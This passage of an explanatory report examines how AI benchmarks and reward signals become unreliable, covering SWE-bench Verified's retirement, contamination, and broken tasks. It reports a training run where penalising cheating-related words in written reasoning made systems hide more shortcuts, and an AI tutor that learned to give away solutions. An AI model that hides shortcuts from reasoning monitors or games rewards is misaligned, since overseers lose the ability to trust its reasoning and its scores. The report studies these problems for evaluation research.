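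One recommendation is to let K grow in proportion to log(pM), so a developer with few comparisons should stop early. But p is hard to know, and the best stopping point also depends on the reward model, so the developer needs some measure of the true reward during training to find it. These studies used an automatic grader as the gold standard, so the exact curves for human preferences may differ.

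Training can also make a system's written reasoning less useful to developers who check it for cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which a penalty on the written reasoning made terms related to cheating 61% less frequent there. But the share of shortcuts that the system took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to figures from the report that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

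### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

A developer can unintentionally train a system on a benchmark, because public test questions and answers end up in the text that language models learn from. Researchers call this contamination. It contributed to the retirement of SWE-bench Verified, which was the standard test of AI programming for about 18 months.

The benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. A system reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and removed those with obvious faults. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same.

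OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 system did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. Some tests rejected correct solutions, for example for not using a function name that the task description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description did not specify.

The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a system that solved all the rest would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. As scores approach 84%, further gains depend increasingly on passing tests that good programming alone can't pass.

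A model can pass the hidden tests by remembering the original solution. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning contained details from the project's later release notes, including the name of an option that the hidden tests required. Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score, though OpenAI did not show that GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory.

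OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three systems, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the task description for some tasks. This makes the scores hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that the ranking was wrong, because OpenAI didn't report whether some systems gained more from memory than others.

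The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest in retiring the benchmark, since contamination can make rivals look better. OpenAI's own system was among those that had memorized solutions, which counts somewhat against this. But, as Ganhotra (2026) complains in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't easily recalculate the ranking without the faulty tasks.

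### How quickly does a test set wear out?

A public test can stay useful for years despite the risk of contamination. After developers had spent almost a decade tuning programs to the same ImageNet pictures, Recht and colleagues found nearly the same ranking on new pictures. The optimizer's curse helps explain why the ranking changed so little.

Suppose developers try 1,000 equally good programs on 10,000 test pictures, and each program has a true accuracy of 75%. The standard error is 0.43 points, so the best score will be only about 1.4 points too high. With a million programs, it would be about 2.1 points too high. Real programs tend to make the same mistakes, which further reduces the effect of luck. Luck has a larger effect on a small test. On 500 tasks with a true success rate of 80%, the best of 1,000 programs would score almost 6 points too high.

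A test becomes unreliable much faster if developers use the scores to work out the answers. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and someone who hasn't read them submits 100 lists of random answers. The best list will score about 56%. But the person can score about 64% by reversing every answer in the lists that scored below 50%, then taking the majority answer to each question across all 100 lists. This works because each list now agrees with the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

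Developers working on ImageNet mostly used scores to decide which designs to keep, and a design that helps on one set of pictures usually helps on similar ones. Training on the answers removes this protection against inflated scores. A system that has memorised a test can get full marks, so there is no statistical limit on the inflation.

Ganhotra cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two older programming benchmarks. Systems did much better on the tasks most similar to their training data than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of this gap may be legitimate, since common kinds of problem appear more often in training data and may also be easier. ImageNet's slow decline as a test is therefore reassuring about repeated selection, but less reassuring about language models that learn from text containing the test.

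### New tasks and new graders

A buyer can avoid the optimizer's curse by using one set of tasks to choose a system and another to measure its success rate, but this leaves fewer tasks for the choice. In the example where true success rates vary around 60% with a standard deviation of 5 points, a buyer with 200 tasks per system who holds back half of them will choose a system that is on average just under 1 point worse than if they had used all 200 to choose. The score on the 100 held-back tasks will be unbiased, but only if the buyer uses it once. A buyer who rejects the winner after seeing this score and tries the next system is selecting on the second set too.

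Developers can similarly train a system with one judge and evaluate it with another. This helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes, and two language models may overrate the same style. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI tutors, which developers often train with simulated students or automatic scores. It describes a study in which training a tutor to get simulated students to solve problems quickly also led it to give away more solutions.

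Measuring whether real students learn is a more independent check. Adak and colleagues note that learning outcomes arrive late and are noisy, while scores for each reply are easy to train on but also to game. Of the 88 studies they coded, 77 evaluated teaching quality, but only 34 measured a later outcome, such as performance on a task.

Fresh tasks prevent a system from remembering the answers, but they can be faulty. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task, for a total of 1,430 reviews on a single benchmark. Replacing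 the tasks regularly requires repeating such checks and makes scores from different years harder to compare.

OpenAI now favours tasks that experts write privately and people grade, though it admits that this takes a lot of resources. Private tests can also be hard for outsiders to assess. Ganhotra notes that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on an internal programming test but gave no results for other companies' systems and did not describe how it had checked the tasks.

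Ganhotra wants every leaderboard, including those for internal tests, to publish its audit results, its checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. A company could do this without revealing the tasks, but buyers would then have to trust whoever did the audit.
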